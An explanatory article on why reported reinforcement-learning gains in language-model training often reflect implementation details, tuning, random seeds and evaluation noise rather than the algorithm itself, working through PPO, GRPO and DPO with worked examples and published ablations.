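# Reproducibility of reinforcement-learning gains in language-model training: implementation details, random seeds and the designs that separate them from the method

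## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what a reported gain contains

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a model acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training (the first stage, in which a network learns to predict text), usually to make answers more helpful or to improve accuracy in mathematics, programming and multi-step computer work. Papers often propose a new algorithm and report that it beats an older one by a few points on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The reported gain can be accurate for the paper's own runs and still be weak evidence about the algorithm, because a training run has many components and a new algorithm rarely changes only one of them.

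### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, with tokens as the actions. A *rollout* is one complete response that the policy generates during training. The software draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same model can answer the same prompt correctly in one rollout and incorrectly in another. The *reward* is the numerical score a rollout receives.

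Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, the developer fine-tunes the model on good answers that people wrote. Next, people rank several model responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give each response a single score. Finally, the developer trains the fine-tuned model, called the policy, to raise that score. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against unit tests, and returns 1 or 0. The name comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI.

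RLVR removes the learned judge, which can be wrong about quality, but the program still has to find the answer in the text, so a correct solution in an unexpected format can earn 0, just like a wrong one. This matters a good deal when someone measures how capable the model was before training.

### From the policy gradient to PPO

Training adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, to raise the expected reward $J$. For a given prompt $x$, this is the sum over all possible answers $y$ of the answer's probability times its reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

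$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a few sampled answers give an estimate of it. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, makes this estimate by sampling answers, multiplying each reward by the gradient that would make that answer more probable, and averaging the results. It then takes a small step in the resulting direction.

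The gradient estimate is right on average but can be extremely noisy. Suppose a policy picks answer A or answer B with equal probability, A earns a reward of 11, B earns 10, and a single weight (the log-odds of A) controls the choice. The gradient of the log-probability is then +1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. The estimate from one sample is the reward times this gradient, so drawing A gives 5.5 and drawing B gives −5. The true gradient is their average, 0.25, so either sample misses it by about twenty times its size. Subtracting the expected reward, 10.5, before multiplying removes the noise in this example, because A then gives 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 and B gives −0.5 × −1/2 = 0.25.

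The 10.5 in this example is a *reward baseline*, and reward minus baseline is the *advantage*. Real tasks never lose their noise so completely, but the average is safe in general, because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The proof needs a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the answer whose reward it corrects.

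Rollouts are expensive, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by tracking the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it, and by limiting how far that ratio can pay off. Their algorithm, PPO, maximises

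$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the token, $s_t$ the text before it and $A_t$ the advantage. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops pushing on the weights once it is more than 1.2 times as probable as before, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it falls below 0.8 times. The minimum keeps the gradient alive when a token has moved the wrong way, for instance when a good token has become less likely.

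Schulman and colleagues tested the clip by removing it, on seven simulated-robot tasks with three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The objective scored 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, though a single task, the half-cheetah, brought that score below zero. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the score by 0.12, which was more than the 0.08 lost by replacing the clip with the best version of a penalty on drift.

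### GRPO, and one question worked by hand

PPO gets its advantages from a *critic*, another network, which learns to predict the reward still to come from any point in a response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for dropping it. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation, and it is hard to train, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the critic has to be accurate at every one. The replacement is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline:

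$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $y_i$ receives the same $A_i$, and PPO's clipped term stays. If $C_{i,t}$ is that term for token $t$ of answer $y_i$, GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the group:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_G}{G}\Big],\qquad \ell_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\big).$$

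Here $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and the last term, a KL penalty, keeps the policy near a fixed reference model. The original run sampled 64 answers per question. It made only one update per batch, so the ratio still equalled 1 when the software computed the gradient, and the clip had no effect. Apart from the normalisation and the KL penalty, that run was close to plain REINFORCE with a group baseline.

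Suppose a model gives eight answers to one question and three are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.375. The variance is 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234, so the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The three positive advantages add up to 3.87 and the five negative ones to −3.87. If all eight answers were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would contribute nothing to the reward part of the update.

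Two programmers can implement even this small calculation differently, because the published formula specifies only "std". The calculation above divides by eight to get the standard deviation. The PyTorch library divides by seven by default, which gives advantages of 1.21 and −0.72 and an update about 6% smaller. Each answer's own reward also enters the group mean, which violates the condition in the proof. Without division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the expected gradient to 7/8 of its length but doesn't change its direction. RLOO, an algorithm that averages only the other seven rewards, removes the shrinkage. Neither difference should matter much by itself, because both multiply every advantage by a constant. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore the size of a gradient. Changes that reweight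 some questions or answers against others are more likely to matter.

Many named algorithms consist of such edits. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, describes each successor of GRPO as GRPO with one or two parts swapped. RLOO changes the baseline. MC-GRPO replaces the mean with a median for groups of two to four answers. S-GRPO changes the sampling so that a model gets more reward for stopping early with a correct answer. Two algorithms with different names may therefore share nearly all their parts, and any gain reported for one over the other could come from the few lines that differ or from any other difference between the runs.

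### What the score measures

Most results come as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an unbiased way to estimate both. Draw $n \ge k$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

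and average over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. For the eight answers above, pass@1 is 0.375 and pass@4 is 1 − 5/70 = 0.93. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.375)⁴ gives 0.85, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. They drew 200 answers per problem, because an estimate from only $k$ answers has high variance.

### The parts of a reported gain

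A reported gain can be written as a sum:

$$\Delta_{\text{reported}} = \Delta_{\text{method}} + \Delta_{\text{tricks}} + \Delta_{\text{tuning}} + \varepsilon_{\text{training seed}} + \varepsilon_{\text{evaluation}} + \delta_{\text{start}}$$

The first term is the one a paper is about. Each of the others can be positive when the method does nothing:

- Tricks: the new algorithm comes with extras such as a wider clipping range or a filter for uninformative questions (DAPO, from 2025, is a well-known bundle), the comparison method goes without them, and the extras alone raise the score.
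- Tuning: the authors search over learning rates for their own algorithm and run the comparison method once at its default settings, so only one of the two gets near its best.
- Training seed: a different random order of data and samples produces a different model, and the new algorithm's one run happens to land high.
- Evaluation: the finished model answers a limited number of problems with randomly sampled tokens, and this time more of the doubtful ones come out right.
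- Starting score: the prompt or the answer-checker fails correct answers from the starting model, and training merely teaches the expected format.

The sum is an accounting convention. A trick may help one method and hurt another, and the split between the first two terms then depends on which of them an experimenter adds first. The two noise terms average out to zero only if authors report all their runs. If they report only the best of several, the noise biases the reported gain.

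These terms can be large. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports the accuracy of each run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, for two relatives of GRPO: a variant called Sign and the comparison method, Dr. GRPO. With seed 42, Sign scores 93.6% and Dr. GRPO scores 82.2%, a gain of 11 points. On the next four seeds, Sign scores between 82.6% and 84.6%, about 2 points ahead of Dr. GRPO on average. A paper that used only seed 42 would have reported a gain about five times as large. On MATH-500, a harder test, Sign averages 3 points less than Dr. GRPO.

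Sometimes a reported gain disappears when it is averaged over several training seeds. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that one training run of a web-browsing agent gained 5.1 points over its supervised starting model, but six training seeds averaged 49.7%, against 49.1% for the starting model. The starting model's score was also uncertain. The 49.1% comes from 11 tasks with five evaluation seeds each, with an interval from 36.4% to 61.9%, and the same model scored 44.7% when the evaluation grew to 25 seeds. That 4.4-point drop, with no change to the weights, is nearly as large as the 5.1-point gain from the single run.

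Seed variation does not always hide differences between methods. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares four variants of the GRPO formula on a one-billion-parameter model over 80 training steps. The variants' two-seed averages range from 0.497 to 0.537, while two seeds of the same variant differ by 0.002 to 0.018. The gap between the best and worst variants is about twice the largest gap between seeds, which hints at a real difference between those two, but two seeds are too few to rank the variants in between. The prompt mattered far more than the formula. Training more than doubled accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but barely changed it when the prompt contained only the question.

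Careful researchers can also give the comparison method an advantage. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps the model's correct answers and trains on them as ordinary examples. The simpler method got a search over nine combinations of learning rate and training length in each setting, 27 runs in total, while GRPO got a single recipe from earlier work. Too little tuning of the simpler method therefore cannot explain a GRPO win, though a GRPO loss would be harder to interpret. The extra tuning also does not remove other confounds, such as the difference in rollouts in the central comparison, where GRPO sampled 19,200 and the simpler method had 14,016.

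### "RL improved this model" and "algorithm A beats algorithm B"

The claim that reinforcement learning improved a model and the claim that algorithm A beats algorithm B rest on different comparisons, though people often confuse them. The first compares a model's score after training with its score before. Tricks and tuning then count as part of the training, and any error in the starting score carries over fully into the reported gain. The second compares two trained models. If both began from the same starting model, an error in that model's score cancels, but the effects of tricks and unequal tuning are fully included in the measured difference. Noise affects both claims, but it is a bigger problem when comparing algorithms because the differences tend to be smaller.

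In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both the gain from training and the differences between algorithms. The trained models beat their starting models at pass@1 in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and in one experiment pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training. They then re-implemented six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, in one software framework with the same batch settings and no KL penalty. The best and worst of the six differed by 1.3 points on 821 held-out problems. For comparison, the seven Dr. GRPO seeds in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* also span 1.3 points, although they all used the same algorithm, on a different model and test.

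The improvement over the starting model is also open to doubt. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples in the prompt, and observed that such models often produce unformatted or nonsensical responses, so part of a rise in pass@1 may come from better formatting. A rise in pass@1 also doesn't establish that the model can solve problems it could not solve before. With enough attempts, the base models overtook the trained ones. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at $k = 128$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contests that result, arguing that training on a curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

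A ranking of algorithms may also hold only under the conditions of the test. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO with the same policy objective and varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In mathematics, with three training seeds, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 rollouts. At batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO tied or beat every PPO variant, so a maths experiment at a single batch size could have produced either ranking. On computer-terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at smaller batches, and all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. The terminal results come from only one training seed, so their error bars cover only evaluation noise. PPO also had help that GRPO, which has no critic, could not use. Its critic was trained in advance and saw reference solutions or, for the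 terminal tasks, the grading tests.

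## Implementation details in PPO, from simulated robots to preference fine-tuning

PPO became known for outscoring TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), which John Schulman and other co-authors had published in 2015. Both algorithms are designed to keep each new policy close to the one that generated the rollouts. TRPO sets an explicit limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old policy and the new one. Enforcing that limit takes a lot of computation, so PPO uses the clip instead. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that most of PPO's lead on simulated robots came from parts of the program other than the clip, which researchers had widely credited for it.

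### Nine additions in the PPO code

The standard PPO program comes from Baselines, a code library that OpenAI published. Engstrom and colleagues found nine additions in it that the PPO paper mentions barely or not at all, and that the corresponding TRPO programs lacked:

- Value clipping discourages the critic's predictions from moving far in one update, much as the PPO clip does for the policy.
- Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards.
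- Orthogonal initialisation sets the networks' starting weights, with a different scale for each layer.
- Learning-rate annealing shrinks the step size as training goes on.
- Reward clipping cuts rewards off at a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
- Observation normalisation rescales the robot's sensor readings to mean 0 and variance 1.
- Observation clipping cuts those readings off, usually at −10 and 10.
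- Tanh activations put the hyperbolic tangent function between the layers of both networks.
- Gradient clipping shrinks any update whose overall gradient norm exceeds 0.5.

Almost any policy-gradient algorithm could include these additions, not just PPO, so they form a stabilisation suite in the sense used here. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO on two tasks with all 16 on/off combinations of the first four, using five seeds and a learning-rate search for each combination. Reward scaling, annealing and initialisation each changed the scores considerably, and PPO needed all three to reach its best results. Value clipping was not among the additions it needed. They did not fully ablate the other five because their computing budget ran out.

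### Four combinations of algorithm and code

The main experiment crosses the two algorithms with the presence or absence of the additions. Full PPO and plain TRPO are the versions that researchers had been comparing. PPO-M is PPO with only its core, and TRPO+ is TRPO with additions of the PPO kind. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each score, on three simulated bodies that learn to move forward:

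| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without (PPO-M) | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions (TRPO+) | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The Walker2d column can be rearranged as a two-by-two table:

| Walker2d | Without additions | With additions | Gain from additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2791 | 3050 | +259 |
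| PPO | 2735 | 3292 | +557 |
| PPO's lead | −56 | +242 | |

The main effect of the additions is their average gain across both algorithms, (259 + 557)/2 = 408 points. The main effect of the algorithm is PPO's average lead over TRPO across both kinds of code, (−56 + 242)/2 = 93 points. The interaction is 557 − 259 = 298 points, the amount by which the additions helped PPO more than TRPO.

Comparing only full PPO with plain TRPO would show a lead of 3292 − 2791 = 501 points, which is the sum of the two main effects. Because the algorithm and the tricks interact, how much of that lead is credited to each depends on which is changed first. Adding the tricks to plain TRPO raises the score by 259 points, and then switching the algorithm raises it by another 242. Switching the algorithm first lowers the score by 56 points, and then adding the tricks raises it by 557. Each main effect is the average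 over these two orders.

The same arithmetic for all three tasks gives the following, where the margins combine the published 95% intervals as if the four scores had independent errors:

| | Lead of full PPO over plain TRPO | Additions | Algorithm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | 408 ± 109 | 93 ± 109 | 298 ± 219 |
| Hopper | 470 | 397 ± 110 | 73 ± 110 | −52 ± 221 |
| Humanoid | 220 | 288 ± 30 | −68 ± 30 | −312 ± 60 |

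On Walker2d and Hopper, the additions account for over 80% of PPO's lead over TRPO, and the algorithm's share is too small to distinguish from zero. On Humanoid, they account for more than the entire lead, since TRPO with the additions beats full PPO by 224 points. The usual ranking therefore reverses when both algorithms have them.

The reversal is somewhat uncertain because the two "with additions" rows do not contain identical additions. PPO used the settings from the Baselines library. TRPO+ used settings chosen by a grid search over the additions, with a schedule for its KL limit in place of learning-rate annealing, and on Humanoid it used a different setting for estimating advantages (0.85, compared with 0.95 for PPO). Some of those 224 points could therefore come from tuning. The broader conclusion does not depend on TRPO+. Within PPO alone, the additions raise the score by 557, 371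 and 132 points on the three tasks, while switching from TRPO to PPO without additions changes it by −56, 99 and 88.

Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO with the additions but no clip. It scored 2867 on Walker2d, 2371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, above PPO-M on every task. Their conclusion that the unclipped version often matches standard PPO holds for Humanoid and roughly for Hopper, but on Walker2d the unclipped version trails by 425 points and the confidence intervals do not overlap. In the ablation by Schulman and colleagues, by contrast, PPO without clipping scored worse than a random policy on average. Learning rates probably explain much of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues' grid search selected policy learning rates for the unclipped version that were between 5 and 7.5 times smaller than those for standard PPO, and clipping is less necessary when policy updates are small.

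The clip also restrains the policy less than its formula suggests. It has no effect on the first step of each batch, so the size of that step depends on the learning rate and the gradient. On Humanoid, ratios regularly exceeded the nominal limit, both with and without the additions. The additions changed the algorithm's behavior as well as its scores. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small, but it rose throughout training in PPO-M, whereas in full PPO it peaked halfway and then fell.

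### When the code departs from the formula

The nine additions were deliberate, but code can also differ from the published method unintentionally. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) traced several published gains to differences between the formula in a paper and the code that produced its results.

The papers in question proposed a new kind of reward baseline. The baseline $\phi(s,a)$ depends on the very action whose reward it corrects. That would bias the gradient estimate, so the papers add a second term to repair the damage:

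$$\hat g = \big(\hat A - \phi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{a\mid s}\big[\phi(s,a)\big].$$

The repaired estimate is right on average for any $\phi$, and a baseline with more information should leave less noise. Tucker and colleagues split the noise into three parts, due to the states the agent visits, the action it picks, and whatever happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the action. On the simulated robots, a learned baseline of this kind left about as much noise as one that used only the state. The reported gains therefore needed another explanation, which Tucker and colleagues found in the open-source code for these methods.

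The code for Q-Prop, one of these methods, divided the first term by the standard deviation of the batch but not the second, which is meant to correct the first. If that standard deviation is 5, the second term gets five times too much weight, and the estimate is biased. Tucker and colleagues ran the original code, a corrected version and TRPO with ten seeds each. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the original beat TRPO, as the Q-Prop paper had reported, but the corrected version only matched TRPO.

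A paper on a related method, Stein control variates, reported cutting the noise by up to six orders of magnitude. Its program trained the value function (the critic) so poorly that an ordinary state-only baseline achieved a comparable reduction. The program also fitted its baseline to the same batch it then used for the update, which introduces bias. After that was corrected, action-dependent and state-only baselines performed equally well. A third program, for the LAX method, had two serious faults in its robot experiments, and its advantage over a state-only baseline disappeared once Tucker and colleagues fixed them.

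The Q-Prop case shows that replicating a gain does not establish its cause. The gain on the robots was real and held across ten seeds, so rerunning the published code with more seeds would have confirmed the score and appeared to confirm the theory. It became clear only after the code was corrected that the gain came from a line of code the paper did not describe. This finding covers robot control, and Tucker and colleagues expect that action-dependent baselines could still help in tasks where a single action can decide the outcome, such as stepping off a cliff.

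### Sweeps over many choices at once

A two-by-two design that turns a whole suite of tricks on or off together can't show which individual choices matter. To find out, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, implemented more than 50 choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks. They sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture or normalisation, and randomly sampled the settings within one group while keeping the rest at good defaults. They varied the learning rate in every group because the best value of many other settings depends on it. They ran each configuration with three seeds and used its median score. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly what a researcher would get by trying 20 random configurations and keeping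 the best.

Starting with smaller weights in the policy's last layer, so that the first actions hardly depend on what the robot observes, raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. This was one of the largest effects, yet papers rarely mention the choice. Observation normalisation was crucial on every task except Hopper. Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Value clipping, a standard part of PPO implementations, hurt performance at every threshold tested.

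The choice of algorithm also mattered more in this sweep than in the two-by-two experiment. The PPO objective did better than the other policy losses on four of the five tasks, and it stayed ahead on the two hardest when each loss had its best settings. The two results are compatible because the sweep did not include TRPO, and the losses that did worst, the plain policy gradient and V-trace, do nothing to keep the new policy near the old one. Having some such restraint seems to matter a good deal, while the choice between PPO's and TRPO's matters much less.

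Besides restraining the policy, new algorithms try to improve the critic. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, studied fixes for the critic in SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), an algorithm that learns from stored experience. SAC's critic tends to overrate actions because the policy favours those the critic has rated too highly. One remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. Nauman and colleagues compared three such remedies with three general ways to regularise a neural network and three ways to keep a network able to learn. Taking one method or none from each family gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 agents, which they trained on 14 tasks with 10 seeds.

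The general methods outperformed the remedies designed for the critic. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside each layer of a network, reduced overestimation more than the remedies designed for that purpose. Periodically resetting the networks was the most robust method when the agent made many updates per step of experience. Adding a critic remedy to an agent that already had general regularisation tended to lower its score. A paper that adds a new critic remedy to plain SAC could therefore report a real gain that would disappear or become a loss if the comparison method had layer normalisation.

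The ranking of techniques varied with the task. Layer normalisation was essential for the simulated dogs, where the agents had mostly failed before, but did very poorly on MetaWorld, a set of tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, worked better there. TOP, one of the critic remedies, did well on the walking and running tasks. All 64 agents are also versions of SAC, so the ranking may not carry over to PPO.

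### Five programs called PPO

Two implementations of the same algorithm can behave very differently even with published hyperparameters. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran PPO from five popular libraries with the same settings on 56 Atari games, five times per game. Agents from Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines beat the human reference score in half of their runs, compared with fewer than 15% for agents from RLlib and Tianshou.

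The three better programs matched each other on average but differed significantly on nine games, partly because Baselines let episodes run past 108,000 frames while the other two stopped them there. Setting a common limit removed the significant differences on three of the nine games. On Atlantis, it lowered Baselines' average score from about 2.09 million points to 0.85 million. Equalising how the programs clip and average gradients, two other suspected causes, removed none of the significant differences.

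Hundal and colleagues tested whether such differences can change a paper's conclusions by using a different library to repeat three experiments from an earlier study of DDPG, another robot-control algorithm. The earlier study had found the best network size, reward scale and batch size. They reproduced only the batch-size result. They also identified 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that had treated implementations as interchangeable.

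### Reproducing PPO on summaries

Language models brought new details with them. In 2020 OpenAI researchers used RLHF with PPO to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and open-source developers found the result hard to repeat. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the whole process with Pythia, a family of open models, and wrote down 25 details. Several of them concern bookkeeping that has no counterpart in robot control:

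- Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, has to be disabled. Otherwise the same weights give a token different probabilities on two passes, and PPO's ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed at all.
- The end-of-text marker and the filler that pads short texts need different tokens. If they share one, the software hides the marker during training and the model never learns to stop.
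- The reward model's score means something only at the end-of-text marker, because its training used only the score at that position. A summary without the marker gets a fixed reward of −1.
- The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, which gives the policy better gradients early on.

The recipe also uses value clipping at 0.2, four years after the robot experiments found it harmful. Those experiments don't establish whether it harms language models too, but its presence shows how easily a setting passes from one codebase to the next.

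The reproduction worked, using one learning rate throughout and four seeds per model size. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two runs of the one-billion-parameter model earned a higher reward than the other runs, counting the KL penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and some of their output was whole sentences without spaces between the words. The code and settings were the same for every seed, so a developer who ran only one seed could have concluded either that PPO works at this size or that it fails.

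The listed details work together, but the list doesn't measure the effect of each one. Huang and colleagues did test reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch, and found that it makes summaries shorter. Because length affects how summaries are judged, even this optional step could affect a comparison of win rates.

### The dispute between PPO and DPO

By then many developers had stopped using PPO for preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, needs no separate reward model and generates no rollouts. It starts from the usual RLHF goal of a high reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The policy that best meets this goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Solving that relation for the reward gives

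$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + C(x).$$

Reward models usually assume that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Substituting the expression for $r$ cancels $C(x)$ and leaves a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

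DPO models soon held many of the best results on academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether the academic PPO runs had simply been weak ones. They began with a batch size of 64 and then added three details one after another: advantage normalisation, a larger batch, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model gave these pass@5 scores:

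| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

In its initial form, PPO performs much worse than DPO at every level of difficulty. Adding advantage normalisation alone reverses the ranking at every level, but it made little difference in the robot sweep by Andrychowicz and colleagues. One plausible reason is the reward, which in the programming runs was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. When correct programs are rare, the size of the raw advantages can vary widely between batches. Because the three details were added one after another, the table doesn't show what a larger batch would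 do without normalisation.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about assistant answers, PPO beat DPO even without the three details. The initial PPO scored 0.706 with an independent reward model, compared with 0.611 for DPO, and adding the details raised PPO only to 0.718. PPO did not always improve on its starting model, however. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the introductory problems, PPO scored 29.4%, slightly below the starting model's 30.0%, while iterative DPO fell to 20.9%.

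DPO was just as sensitive, though mainly to its data. When Xu and colleagues applied it to a safety dataset, starting from a model trained on quite different text, 55.4% of the resulting model's answers were safe. This rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset. It reached 99.9% after several rounds of DPO on the model's own newly generated answers, labelled by a reward model. PPO reached 99.5%, and its answers were still more helpful.

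A small example in the same paper shows why the data matter so much. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model never gives the third, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero, so it is equally low for a policy that always gives the first answer and for one that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first otherwise. PPO's KL penalty rules out the latter policy because it is computed on answers that the policy itself generates.

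The comparison therefore changes both the loss and the source of the answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the same confound, because PPO trains on text that the current policy generates, while DPO trains on a fixed collection written beforehand. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates the two factors by keeping the DPO loss and varying how many training steps pass before the model that writes the answers gets the latest weights. When that number is 1, DPO is fully online, like GRPO, so any remaining difference between DPO and GRPO cannot come from stale answers.

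Reports from developers are harder to interpret. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, states that PPO with a purpose-built reward model gave no improvement over DPO, and the developers chose a DPO variant. Given the APPS results, this could mean that PPO had no advantage to give, or that the implementation lacked one of a few details.

### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

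Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama 2 and Code Llama, which are several generations old, and research attention has largely moved to GRPO and its relatives. The question of implementation details also applies to these newer methods. In 2026, Wei and colleagues found that whether PPO or GRPO performs better at mathematics depends on batch size, which parallels the batch-size row in the table above. Meanwhile, researchers have proposed dozens of DPO variants, each with a reported advantage.

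Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared several direct alignment algorithms under one procedure. Some, such as ORPO and ASFT, had merged supervised fine-tuning into the preference loss and had no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method a separate fine-tuning stage and a $\beta$, then searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. The remaining difference was that losses that score each answer by itself did worse than losses that compare the two answers in a pair, as DPO does.

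*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about a larger set of methods. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 losses from the DPO family, using five seeds for each loss and keeping all other settings fixed. No variant beat DPO on GSM8K by a statistically significant margin, but this does not show that they are all equal. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points. With 19 comparisons, significance required a p-value below 0.0026, and given the noise in DPO's five runs, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to reach that threshold.

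Using the same settings for every method can also make a comparison unfair. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, a variant that averages log-probabilities over the length of an answer. With that $\beta$, the term inside $\sigma$ moves by 1 in DPO when the log-probability gap between two whole answers changes by 10, whereas in SimPO the gap has to change by 10 per token. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO at this model size, and a poorly matched $\beta$ might account for some of the difference.

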